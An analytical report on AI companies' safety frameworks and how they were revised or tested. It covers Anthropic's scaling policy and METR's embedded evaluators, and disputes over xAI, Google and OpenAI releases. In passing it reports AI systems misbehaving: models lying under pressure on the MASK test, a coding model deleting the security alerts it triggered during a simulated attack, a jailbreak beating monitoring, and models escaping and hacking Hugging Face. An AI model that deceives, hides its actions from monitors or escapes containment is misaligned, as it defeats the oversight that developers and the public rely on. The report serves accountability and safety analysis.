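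Only five companies appear on both scorecards. Among them, both rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last, but SaferAI ranks Meta third and Google DeepMind fourth, while the Index reverses that order. SaferAI's scores for the two differ by less than one percentage point before rounding. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework sets out how its models could lead to particular catastrophes and covers monitoring after release in more detail, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases like "if deemed necessary". They attribute the Index's different result to its wider range of evidence, which includes safety research and system cards.

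That can't be the whole explanation, because the Index also graded Google DeepMind above Meta on frameworks alone, with a C against a C-. For that domain, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence but had its own panel do the grading. Both companies had updated their frameworks, so the panel was grading newer documents, and it may also have cared less about discretionary wording. The gaps are too small to justify choosing between Meta and Google DeepMind based on either ranking.

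The two scorecards also cover different companies. SaferAI scored only companies that had published a framework, so DeepSeek and Mistral, which had not, received no score. The Index covers both but leaves out Amazon and Microsoft, which sell AI to many businesses.

### Objections and replies

The Future of Life Institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its worries. The index's 37 indicators include whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable, and whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company could have good reasons to decline both.

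The institute replies that it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and it publishes the evidence they saw. The institute's views probably affect the level of the grades more than the order. Judging from the published scores, Anthropic would get a B- and OpenAI a C+ if the existential safety domain were left out, but the top four companies would stay in the same order. Readers who think the existential danger is remote can reasonably ignore the Fs in that domain and still learn from the other grades.

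Companies score higher on both scorecards when they describe their safety practices in writing, as they did in the study of the White House commitments by Wang and colleagues. Amazon got SaferAI's highest mark for security measures, 74%, with a description that fills nearly three pages and names its encryption standards. xAI got zero because it said only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". The Index doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose enough.

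SaferAI replies that a framework is supposed to let others judge a plan before anything goes wrong. But a company could define a capability threshold clearly, set it far too high to catch a dangerous model, and still score well. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and say that only independent auditing could show whether a company follows its framework.

The panels are small. Two SaferAI researchers split the criteria between them for the first round of scoring, and two more checked the results. To guard against bias, SaferAI published more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions, so a company that disputes a mark can challenge the explanation. The Index publishes some of its reviewers' comments but keeps their individual grades confidential, so an outsider can't tell whether a C means that all seven reviewers agreed or that some gave a B and others a D.

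Standards from aviation and nuclear power may also be a poor fit. Engineers in those industries can estimate the chance of a failure from decades of accidents and near misses. An AI company estimating the annual chance of a catastrophe would rely heavily on guesswork, and a precise number might give false comfort. SaferAI's researchers describe their criteria as an aspiration and concede that AI may need methods nobody has invented. But they argue that some AI disasters could be irreversible, so the industry can't count on learning from accidents as airlines did. The objection is strongest against the criteria that require numbers and has little force against those that require an internal auditor or a senior executive responsible for risk, on which companies also did badly.

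Mistral, which came last in the Index, told Axios that the approach penalises open models. Customers can download its models and build in the safety controls they need, and Mistral thinks it risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone else. It has a point about at least one indicator, which measures whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards by training a model further. Stopping them is very hard once they have their own copy. But a company with open models can still publish a safety framework, which Mistral promised to do in Seoul in 2024 and still hadn't done when the Index came out.

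Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies, and took the number of replies as a sign that they cared. Five of the nine companies replied. xAI had answered the survey for the previous edition but didn't answer this one.

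## Anthropic's promise to pause, and what replaced it

Of the four companies the Index's panel criticised for weakening their promises to pause, Anthropic has left the fullest record of how it did so. It published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has issued eight more versions since, each with a note of what changed. Anthropic's web page on the policy, last updated on December 2, 2026, lists version 3.4 as the latest.

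### The original if-then rules

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was a set of if-then rules. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined levels of capability and, for each one, the safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable. Anthropic called these AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If it couldn't put the right safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and release.

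Under the rule for biological weapons, for example, a model reaches the threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon that might cause a catastrophe. The matching safeguards, ASL-3, include filters on the model's inputs and outputs, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and tighter security for the model's weights.

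The rule applied for the first time in May 2025. Evaluators found that Claude Opus 4 might be able to help novices build biological weapons, and it became the first Anthropic model to trigger ASL-3, according to the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that someone could "try to synthesize something like COVID". Anthropic had the safeguards ready and released the model with them, so it didn't have to pause.

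By then it had already loosened some of the rules.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | If-then levels and the promise to pause |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | More flexible testing; a new threshold for models that speed up AI research |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests by the time a model reaches the current level |
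| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Complete rewrite, without the old promise to pause |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research; a statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | More power over outside reviews for the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revised threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapon |
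| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Revised threshold for AI research; Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a risk report |

In October 2024 Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of its own rules in their first year. One round of tests finished three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as prompting it to reason step by step, so they might have understated what it could do. Anthropic judged that the risk was minimal, which is plausible for the three-day delay. But it dealt with most of the shortfalls by changing the rules. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, and replaced a required safety margin that its methods couldn't measure with confidence with a more general requirement.

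The change in version 2.2 took effect in the same month that Opus 4 triggered ASL-3. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The argument is fair, but the change made the standard easier to meet just when Anthropic had to meet it.

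### The old wording and the new

The quotations below come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which is version 2.2, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which is version 3.4.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| The promise | "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards keep the risk acceptable | "we would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" |
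| If competitors carry on | In a footnote, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", of the strictest safeguards |

Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have been in breach if it released a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, unless a careless competitor had built such a model first and Anthropic had lowered its requirements. Anthropic also decided which safeguards were adequate. Under version 3.4, it could in most cases release the same model without a breach, provided it had strongly considered waiting, which outsiders have no way to check.

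### What version 3 requires

Version 3 still has capability thresholds, but most of the demanding safeguards attached to them are now recommendations for every developer. For example, if AI could automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to argue convincingly that not even its own chief executive could misuse the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic hasn't promised to follow these recommendations on its own, so falling short of them wouldn't breach a commitment.

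Anthropic has made a firmer promise about the biological threshold that Opus 4 triggered. It says it "will maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, so it would break that promise if it removed its filters for biological weapons without replacing them with something at least as strong.

The **Frontier Safety Roadmap** is a public list of Anthropic's safety goals. Anthropic describes them as "not hard commitments", so missing one isn't a breach, but failing to report the miss would be. Anthropic also says it will "strive to avoid" lowering a goal just because it can't reach it.

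One of Anthropic's goals was to find ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward scheme combined. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it reached this goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early, with an automated system that it compared with reward schemes run between April and September. A goal like this is specific enough to miss, but Anthropic itself judges whether it has been met.

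Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that describes the dangers its models pose, the safeguards in place, and why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a chapter on misaligned models that presents its argument in eight numbered claims. One is that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. The chapter also includes a review of the argument by Claude, Anthropic's own model.

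Anthropic would be in breach if it issued a report more than six months after the last one, or if it kept quiet for more than 30 days after determining that a model in internal use posed significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than any model it had publicly analysed. It could still go ahead with a model described as dangerous in the report without being in breach. If it relied heavily on the argument that competitors' models were just as bad, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve the report, and the report would have to explain the comparison.

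At least 200 employees must see each report without redactions. Until July, all staff with ordinary clearance were entitled to the unredacted report, but they now get a version with minimal redactions. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously.

**External review.** If a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and its public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusions, Anthropic must have an outside organisation review the report and publish its comments. Skipping this review would be a breach, but Anthropic's own leaders and oversight bodies decide whether both conditions hold. The trust can also demand a review at any time.

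Anthropic has gone beyond this minimum. METR reviewed the section of Anthropic's February report on automated research when Anthropic hadn't concluded that any model crossed the threshold. In its review, published in May, METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude to show much about the risk. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to change its plans after a bad review.

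**Commitments that depend on competitors.** These contain what is left of the promise to pause.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise | What would be a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a model over the AI research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead | Pressing on without that argument while far ahead |
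| There is strong evidence that every competitor at that level has contained the risk | Match or beat their safety, and delay until it does | Pressing on with weaker safeguards than theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Making no real effort; a delay isn't required |

The table has no row for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is when a promise to pause would matter most. The footnote in version 2.2 already gave Anthropic a way out if the careless competitor passed a threshold, and now Anthropic promises only to consider pausing. The remaining commitments also apply only when there is "clear" or "strong" evidence about other companies' secret work. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies and will have to use its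 judgement, so a breach would be hard to prove without knowing what Anthropic knew.

### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this hadn't happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

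The argument rests on a comparison between two risks. Let *a* be the yearly chance that Anthropic's own models cause a catastrophe. Let *d* be the amount by which a pause would raise the danger from everyone else, as customers, researchers and political influence moved to less careful companies. A pause makes the world safer only if

a > d

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *a* is 1 in 1,000. If *d* is 2 in 1,000, pausing does more harm than good, but if *d* is 1 in 10,000, pausing removes nine-tenths of the risk that Anthropic adds. Nobody knows the real value of *d*, and Anthropic, which is estimating it, would lose sales by pausing.

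Kaplan was blunter, telling TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, which also quotes the remark, describes the old policy as a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has given a different reason. He says the old policy created pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. If a finding of danger can halt the company's main project, everyone working on that project has a reason to hope for a different finding, and the people who run the tests are their colleagues.

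Anthropic's records give this some support. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. To its credit, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. But if testers can't easily tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, a rule that stops everything at that threshold gives them a strong reason to decide that it hasn't.

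### What critics say about the change

In 2024 Hermle and Leicht predicted that companies would drop policies of this kind when they became inconvenient. Anthropic dropped its promise less than two and a half years after making it, when its models had already begun to reach the thresholds, so the prediction seems to have been right. Anthropic would answer that it changed the policy because pausing alone would be futile, not because it would be expensive.

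The promises Anthropic kept don't show whether it dropped the rest because pausing would be futile or because it would be inconvenient. Anthropic still promises to pause when it is well ahead or when everyone else is being careful too. A company worried only about futility would keep those promises, because a pause could work in those situations. But they are also the easiest promises to keep, since a company loses less by pausing when it has a big lead or when its competitors are all careful.

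The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had broken promises on which many people had based important decisions. Some of those people may have been its own employees. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it, so that those companies copy it. If the promise to pause was one of those practices, Anthropic benefited from it while it was easy to keep and withdrew it before keeping it required much sacrifice.

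The deeper objection to the new policy is that if a promise to pause lapses when pausing becomes expensive, it gives outsiders little more than a prediction of what the company would have done anyway.

But a forecast can be more useful than a promise the company wouldn't have kept. Governments that believed Anthropic would pause might have seen less need for laws, and they now know not to count on it. The change itself wasn't safety-washing, because Anthropic announced it and gave its reasons instead of continuing to advertise a promise it had dropped. That judgment would change if Anthropic had stopped believing in the promise months earlier, but no public evidence shows that it had.

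### A separate framework for California

The Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary. Anthropic has a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for SB 53, California's AI safety law. SB 53 counts an incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries as catastrophic, while the Responsible Scaling Policy is about threats to human existence or to the stability of the world.

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleges that Anthropic has put its detailed commitments in a policy that isn't binding and that its binding framework lacks detail. SB 53 gives any company a reason to do this, because the company could be fined for breaking each promise it adds to the binding framework, and making the same promise in a voluntary policy is less risky.

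Anthropic says it uses separate documents to keep its voluntary policy focused on the gravest risks and stop it from growing to cover "every obligation we face". That explains why the compliance framework exists, but not why it leaves out the stronger promises. If Anthropic wanted California to be able to enforce its promise to delay when far ahead, it could copy that promise into the framework.

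Although the policy is voluntary, Anthropic could break SB 53's ban on misleading statements if it used a Risk Report to hide a known danger. It would not break the ban by honestly reporting a serious danger and then releasing the model.

### METR moves in

So much now depends on Anthropic's own judgement that it matters who can check it. In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and on October 15 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started.

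The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gives them laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors. It encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside the largest banks.

A Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the terms on publication. METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as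 long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

This improves on the frameworks that SaferAI graded in 2025, when all twelve companies scored zero on whether they promised not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish. But METR has no power to stop anything. Unlike a bank examiner, who has a regulator's authority, METR is inside Anthropic at the company's invitation.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic couldn't take back, and too many personal ties to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks many METR employees would fail the independence rules that apply to accountants.

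Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its Risk Reports exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company, or with a family member, partner or housemate there, but not friends of people there. METR is funded by donations, though AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. Its published work is better evidence of independence than any of these rules. METR wrote that Anthropic's report failed to support its own conclusion, which an evaluator afraid of losing its access would be unlikely to write. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because a frank evaluator with no power can only hope that someone with power reads its work.

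### The redacted evidence

METR published two assessments on November 5. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from them, a broader right than the October terms describe. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators were free to share their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

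That is a good reason if it's true, because a description of how to speed up AI research would help the competitors whose carelessness Anthropic worries about. But the redactions also mean readers have to take METR's word for its conclusions, when publishing was meant to spare them from having to take Anthropic's. METR is allowed to describe the redactions, which helps a little because it could list the kinds of important evidence that were missing.

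The assessments concerned the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI capabilities are improving at double the normal rate, probably because AI is doing the research. In the policy's example, a normal year makes training nine times as effective, through three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient. At double the rate, two years' progress would happen in one, making training 9 × 9, or 81, times as effective.

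Anthropic revised this definition in July. It now says the threshold isn't crossed if AI tools double the speed of research but other obstacles halve it, leaving the overall pace unchanged, since the trend may simply continue. The change makes sense if the worry is runaway acceleration, but it also makes the threshold harder to reach.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it also considered a speed-up of more than two "plausible". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have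 been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but says those models might already have crossed what it calls Anthropic's "early warning threshold". Without the private report, outsiders could not have known how close the models were to that threshold.

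Five days later, Anthropic amended the prospectus it was preparing for investors to say that it had met the threshold, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen in current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, said that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the prospectus is about where the research is heading.

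The announcement fits Karnofsky's account, since the new policy let Anthropic admit to crossing a line without having to stop. But this is only one case, and a company about to sell shares has separate legal reasons to be frank. Crossing the line also had few automatic consequences. Anthropic would have to delay only if it had clear evidence that every competitor was well behind, or that all competitors at its level were safer. Even the duty to get an outside review depends on whether a particular model is over the threshold.

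### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The Center is the non-profit behind the benchmark study that gave "safetywashing" its technical meaning. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cite the February decision to drop the unilateral promise to pause. The signers range from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. The institute also criticised Anthropic for the race towards self-building AI, according to Techkoll's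 *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

Both grounds are hard to dismiss. Anthropic says in its filing that it expects AI to double the pace of progress, and it now says in its policy that it can't commit to the strictest safeguards on its own. The two grounds also reinforce each other, because automated research is the danger for which a pause would matter most, and Anthropic gave up its promise to pause nine months before announcing that it had reached the threshold.

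In his defence, Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on who builds AI and how. A company at the frontier can invent safeguards, publish them and push others to copy them, which he thinks works better for a leader than a follower. He accepts that being ahead also speeds up the field. He considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, but says that if Anthropic stopped believing AI could be built safely, "we would stop". In the same essay, he proposes laws that would require outside evaluators at AI companies and put speed limits on AI that improves itself.

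This answers the charge of hypocrisy fairly well. A company can consistently want everyone to slow down and refuse to slow down alone, just as a country can want disarmament and keep its weapons until others agree. The argument is less convincing against the charge of being unsafe, because the signers object to what Anthropic is building, whatever its reasons. Anthropic came first on both safety scorecards, but it scored only a C+ on one and 34% on the other, so it may be safer than its competitors and still not be safe.

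Anthropic's best answer was a pause, announced twelve days after the statement. In an essay published on November 30, Amodei said that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Version 3.4 did not require an unconditional pause of this kind, and a newly listed company gives up sales by holding back its products. So the new wording did not mean that Anthropic would never pause.

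The pause applies to general release, but the signers were mainly worried about AI that speeds up AI research, and a company can use a model for that internally without releasing it. The pause also isn't a commitment under the policy, so Anthropic can end it whenever it judges that its safeguards have caught up.

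## OpenAI, Google and xAI: releases tested against the companies' own rules

Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause before the promise had prevented a release. xAI, Google and OpenAI kept their rules but released models that seemed to break them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes three of these disputes for the Midas Project, the watchdog group that also criticised Anthropic's framework for California. The Midas Project made some of the accusations itself, so its account is one side of the argument. A fourth release, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, is a harder test than the others because the rule in question required the company to halt development.

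### xAI's limit on lying

xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025, which Gallagher says consisted largely of placeholders. A fuller version followed in August, six months after the deadline xAI had set itself. It contained an unusually clear rule: xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK.

MASK measures whether a model says what it believes, whether or not the belief is true. The tester first asks neutral questions to find out what the model believes, then puts it under pressure to say something else. For example, a model might say that a brand of pushchair has been recalled when asked plainly, but tell a parent that there has been no recall when told to act as the manufacturer's press officer. MASK counts this as a lie. If the model had believed all along that there was no recall, the same answer would be an honest mistake. Lying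 on this test is a reasonable warning sign for loss of control, because a developer who can't trust a model's answers will have trouble supervising it.

A week after publishing the rule, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, with a MASK score of 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI argued that the threshold didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. She replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with a coding agent, which takes actions, than with a chatbot. xAI is partly right, since programmers rarely ask a coding tool to act as a press officer, but they do need a true answer when they ask it whether their code works.

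As Gallagher states the rule, it has no exception for coding models. xAI could have written one in a sentence before the release, and explaining it afterwards is much less convincing. If the August framework had no such exception, the release was a breach. Nobody could have fined xAI for it, because California's SB 53 was not yet in force.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but she also puts it just below the threshold, so she must mean dishonesty.)

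With a numerical limit, outsiders can tell whether a company has broken its own rule. They can see that 71.9 is above xAI's limit of 50 without reading the company's internal emails. Those with access to a model can also run the questions themselves and check the company's figure.

The rule also encourages the company to aim for the limit. A score of 49% is what one would expect from a developer that worked on honesty only until its model met the rule, though a model could also get that score by chance. The limit was lenient too, since a model passes even if it lies in 49 of every 100 conversations where it is pressured to lie.

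The score is also imprecise. On a test of 1,000 questions, for example, a result of 49% has a margin of error of about three points either way, so the true rate could easily be 51%. A model with a true rate of 51% would still score 50% or lower on a little over a quarter of such tests, and a company that ran five tests with fresh questions would have about a four-in-five chance of passing at least one. Nothing in Gallagher's account suggests that xAI did this, but a good rule would fix the questions, the settings and the number of attempts in advance.

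### Google and the model behind Deep Think

In its Frontier Safety Framework, as Gallagher quotes it, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer reasoning before it answers. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

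That comparison overstates the update's effect. Longer reasoning tends to raise puzzle scores even when the underlying model stays the same, so the previous version of Deep Think would be a fairer baseline. ARC-AGI-2 also doesn't measure dangerous capabilities. But the rule's only test is whether performance rose materially, and a score 2.7 times as high seems to meet it.

The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said that Deep Think was running on Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model still applied. That answer is inadequate because the passage Gallagher quotes is about what an update can do, not only about new models. Google later added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations that confirm that the model was safe to launch", though the public has only the spokesperson's word for this. If it did, Google may well have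 kept its promise, because the quoted passage requires evaluations but doesn't mention publishing them.

A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, which the timing fits but doesn't prove. If so, people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. The question also matters legally, because SB 53 requires a published summary of risk assessments with each new frontier model. Google had been late before, publishing the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 weeks after making the model available.

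This would be the easiest of these disputes to settle. Google could say which model Deep Think was running on that week and give the dates and results of the additional evaluations.

### What "High" required of GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's rules are more detailed, and the argument about them depends on how a table is laid out. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the advice of its Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

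A model reaches "High" in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that limit cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The framework's entry for this level says, in summary:

| Column | Contents |
|---|---|
| Risk | Attackers could automate their work and do much more of it. "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model could also get past the systems OpenAI uses to contain and monitor it |
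| Safeguards | Security controls; protection against misuse, for external release; protection against misalignment, for large-scale internal deployment |

Misalignment means that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Long-range autonomy is a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without human direction.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. Fortune (2026) quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling it the company's first model to hit "high" for cybersecurity. But according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold and couldn't rule it out, because it was the first model to pass the required level on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests. In one test, it completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks, compared with eight for its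 predecessor.

In another simulated attack, run before OpenAI closed a loophole, the model found a key left in a log. It used the key to get into the system that collected security alerts and deleted the alerts it had set off. It was following OpenAI's instruction to attack the network, but a model with these skills would be hard to supervise if it disobeyed.

**Safeguards against misuse.** OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and required identity checks from people who often used its riskier abilities. The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to find a trick that, with up to 200 tries per request, defeated the monitoring on 78% of a set of prohibited requests. The Safety Advisory Group still found that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is the framework's standard and has no numerical threshold.

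**Safeguards against misalignment.** OpenAI monitored its staff's use of Codex, but only after the fact, and conceded in the system card that this was not "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". In a note, it said it had recently realised that its framework was ambiguous and could be read as requiring misalignment safeguards for a High cyber rating alone. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only if the model also had long-range autonomy.

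The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by not following its own framework. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group had misread the rule, but agreed that the wording was ambiguous.

OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework, which describes its safeguards as specific to each risk. The only misalignment risk in the cyber entry depends on autonomy, and a model that can't act for long without direction probably can't carry out the sabotage the safeguard is meant to prevent.

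But the text favours the critics. The condition about autonomy is in the risk column, while the only condition on the requirement in the safeguards column is that the internal deployment be large-scale. In another table, the framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI might use to show that a model is safe from misalignment. That suggests OpenAI was supposed to prove low autonomy in a safeguards report, not use it as a reason to skip the report. Gallagher notes that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous.

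Even on its own reading of its rules, OpenAI needed to know whether the model had long-range autonomy, and it admits in the system card that it had no robust test for this. When OpenAI couldn't rule out dangerous hacking ability, it treated the model as High as a precaution, but it took no such precaution about autonomy. The evidence it had was mixed. US government testers saw the model still making progress after tens of hours of analysis, and OpenAI wrote that the attack simulations suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios it was given by the security firm Irregular.

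If California sued OpenAI under SB 53, a court would presumably start with the table. The law exempts misleading statements made in good faith, but it doesn't obviously excuse a company that fails to follow its framework, so a sincere misreading of its own rule might not be a defence.

OpenAI's records could show whether the misreading was sincere. In its framework, the company commits to documenting the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. If records from 2025 show that the group always meant the safeguards to depend on autonomy, OpenAI's explanation is probably true. If that reading first appears in early 2026, when the safeguards weren't ready, the explanation looks much more like an excuse.

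### GPT-6 Astra reaches "Critical"

Five months after the Codex release, two models under test at OpenAI escaped and hacked Hugging Face. Misalignment safeguards inside a company are meant to address this kind of danger. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring at the time did not cover every training run and test in which models used tools. Soon afterwards, OpenAI began to suspect that another model, Astra, had reached the top level of its framework.

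A model is "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. The framework's strongest rule covers such models and requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards and security would meet a Critical standard.

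OpenAI's own announcements, which also include *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Immediately after the Hugging Face hack | Stopped running frontier models in its research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet |
| For two weeks after the hack | Paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's |
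| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and paused Astra work that didn't meet new security controls |
| August 18 | Still had its largest planned training run on hold, along with a "significant number" of smaller jobs |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

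Only part of this was a pause in Astra itself, and work that met the new controls continued throughout. OpenAI describes the large run it held back until August 28 as training for future versions of Astra, so the longest delay it has dated affected a successor. It says it also delayed parts of Astra's release, but its announcements don't give the planned date, so outsiders can't tell how long customers waited. The model came out 27 days after the first warning.

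The two-week pause is also weak evidence for the framework, because OpenAI attributes it to the hack. A company whose models have just broken into someone else's computers has reason to pause and review its security even without a published policy. The framework deserves more credit for what happened on August 7. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra one night and announced new restrictions the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), which broke the news, reported that the framework required the slowdown.

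### What it cost

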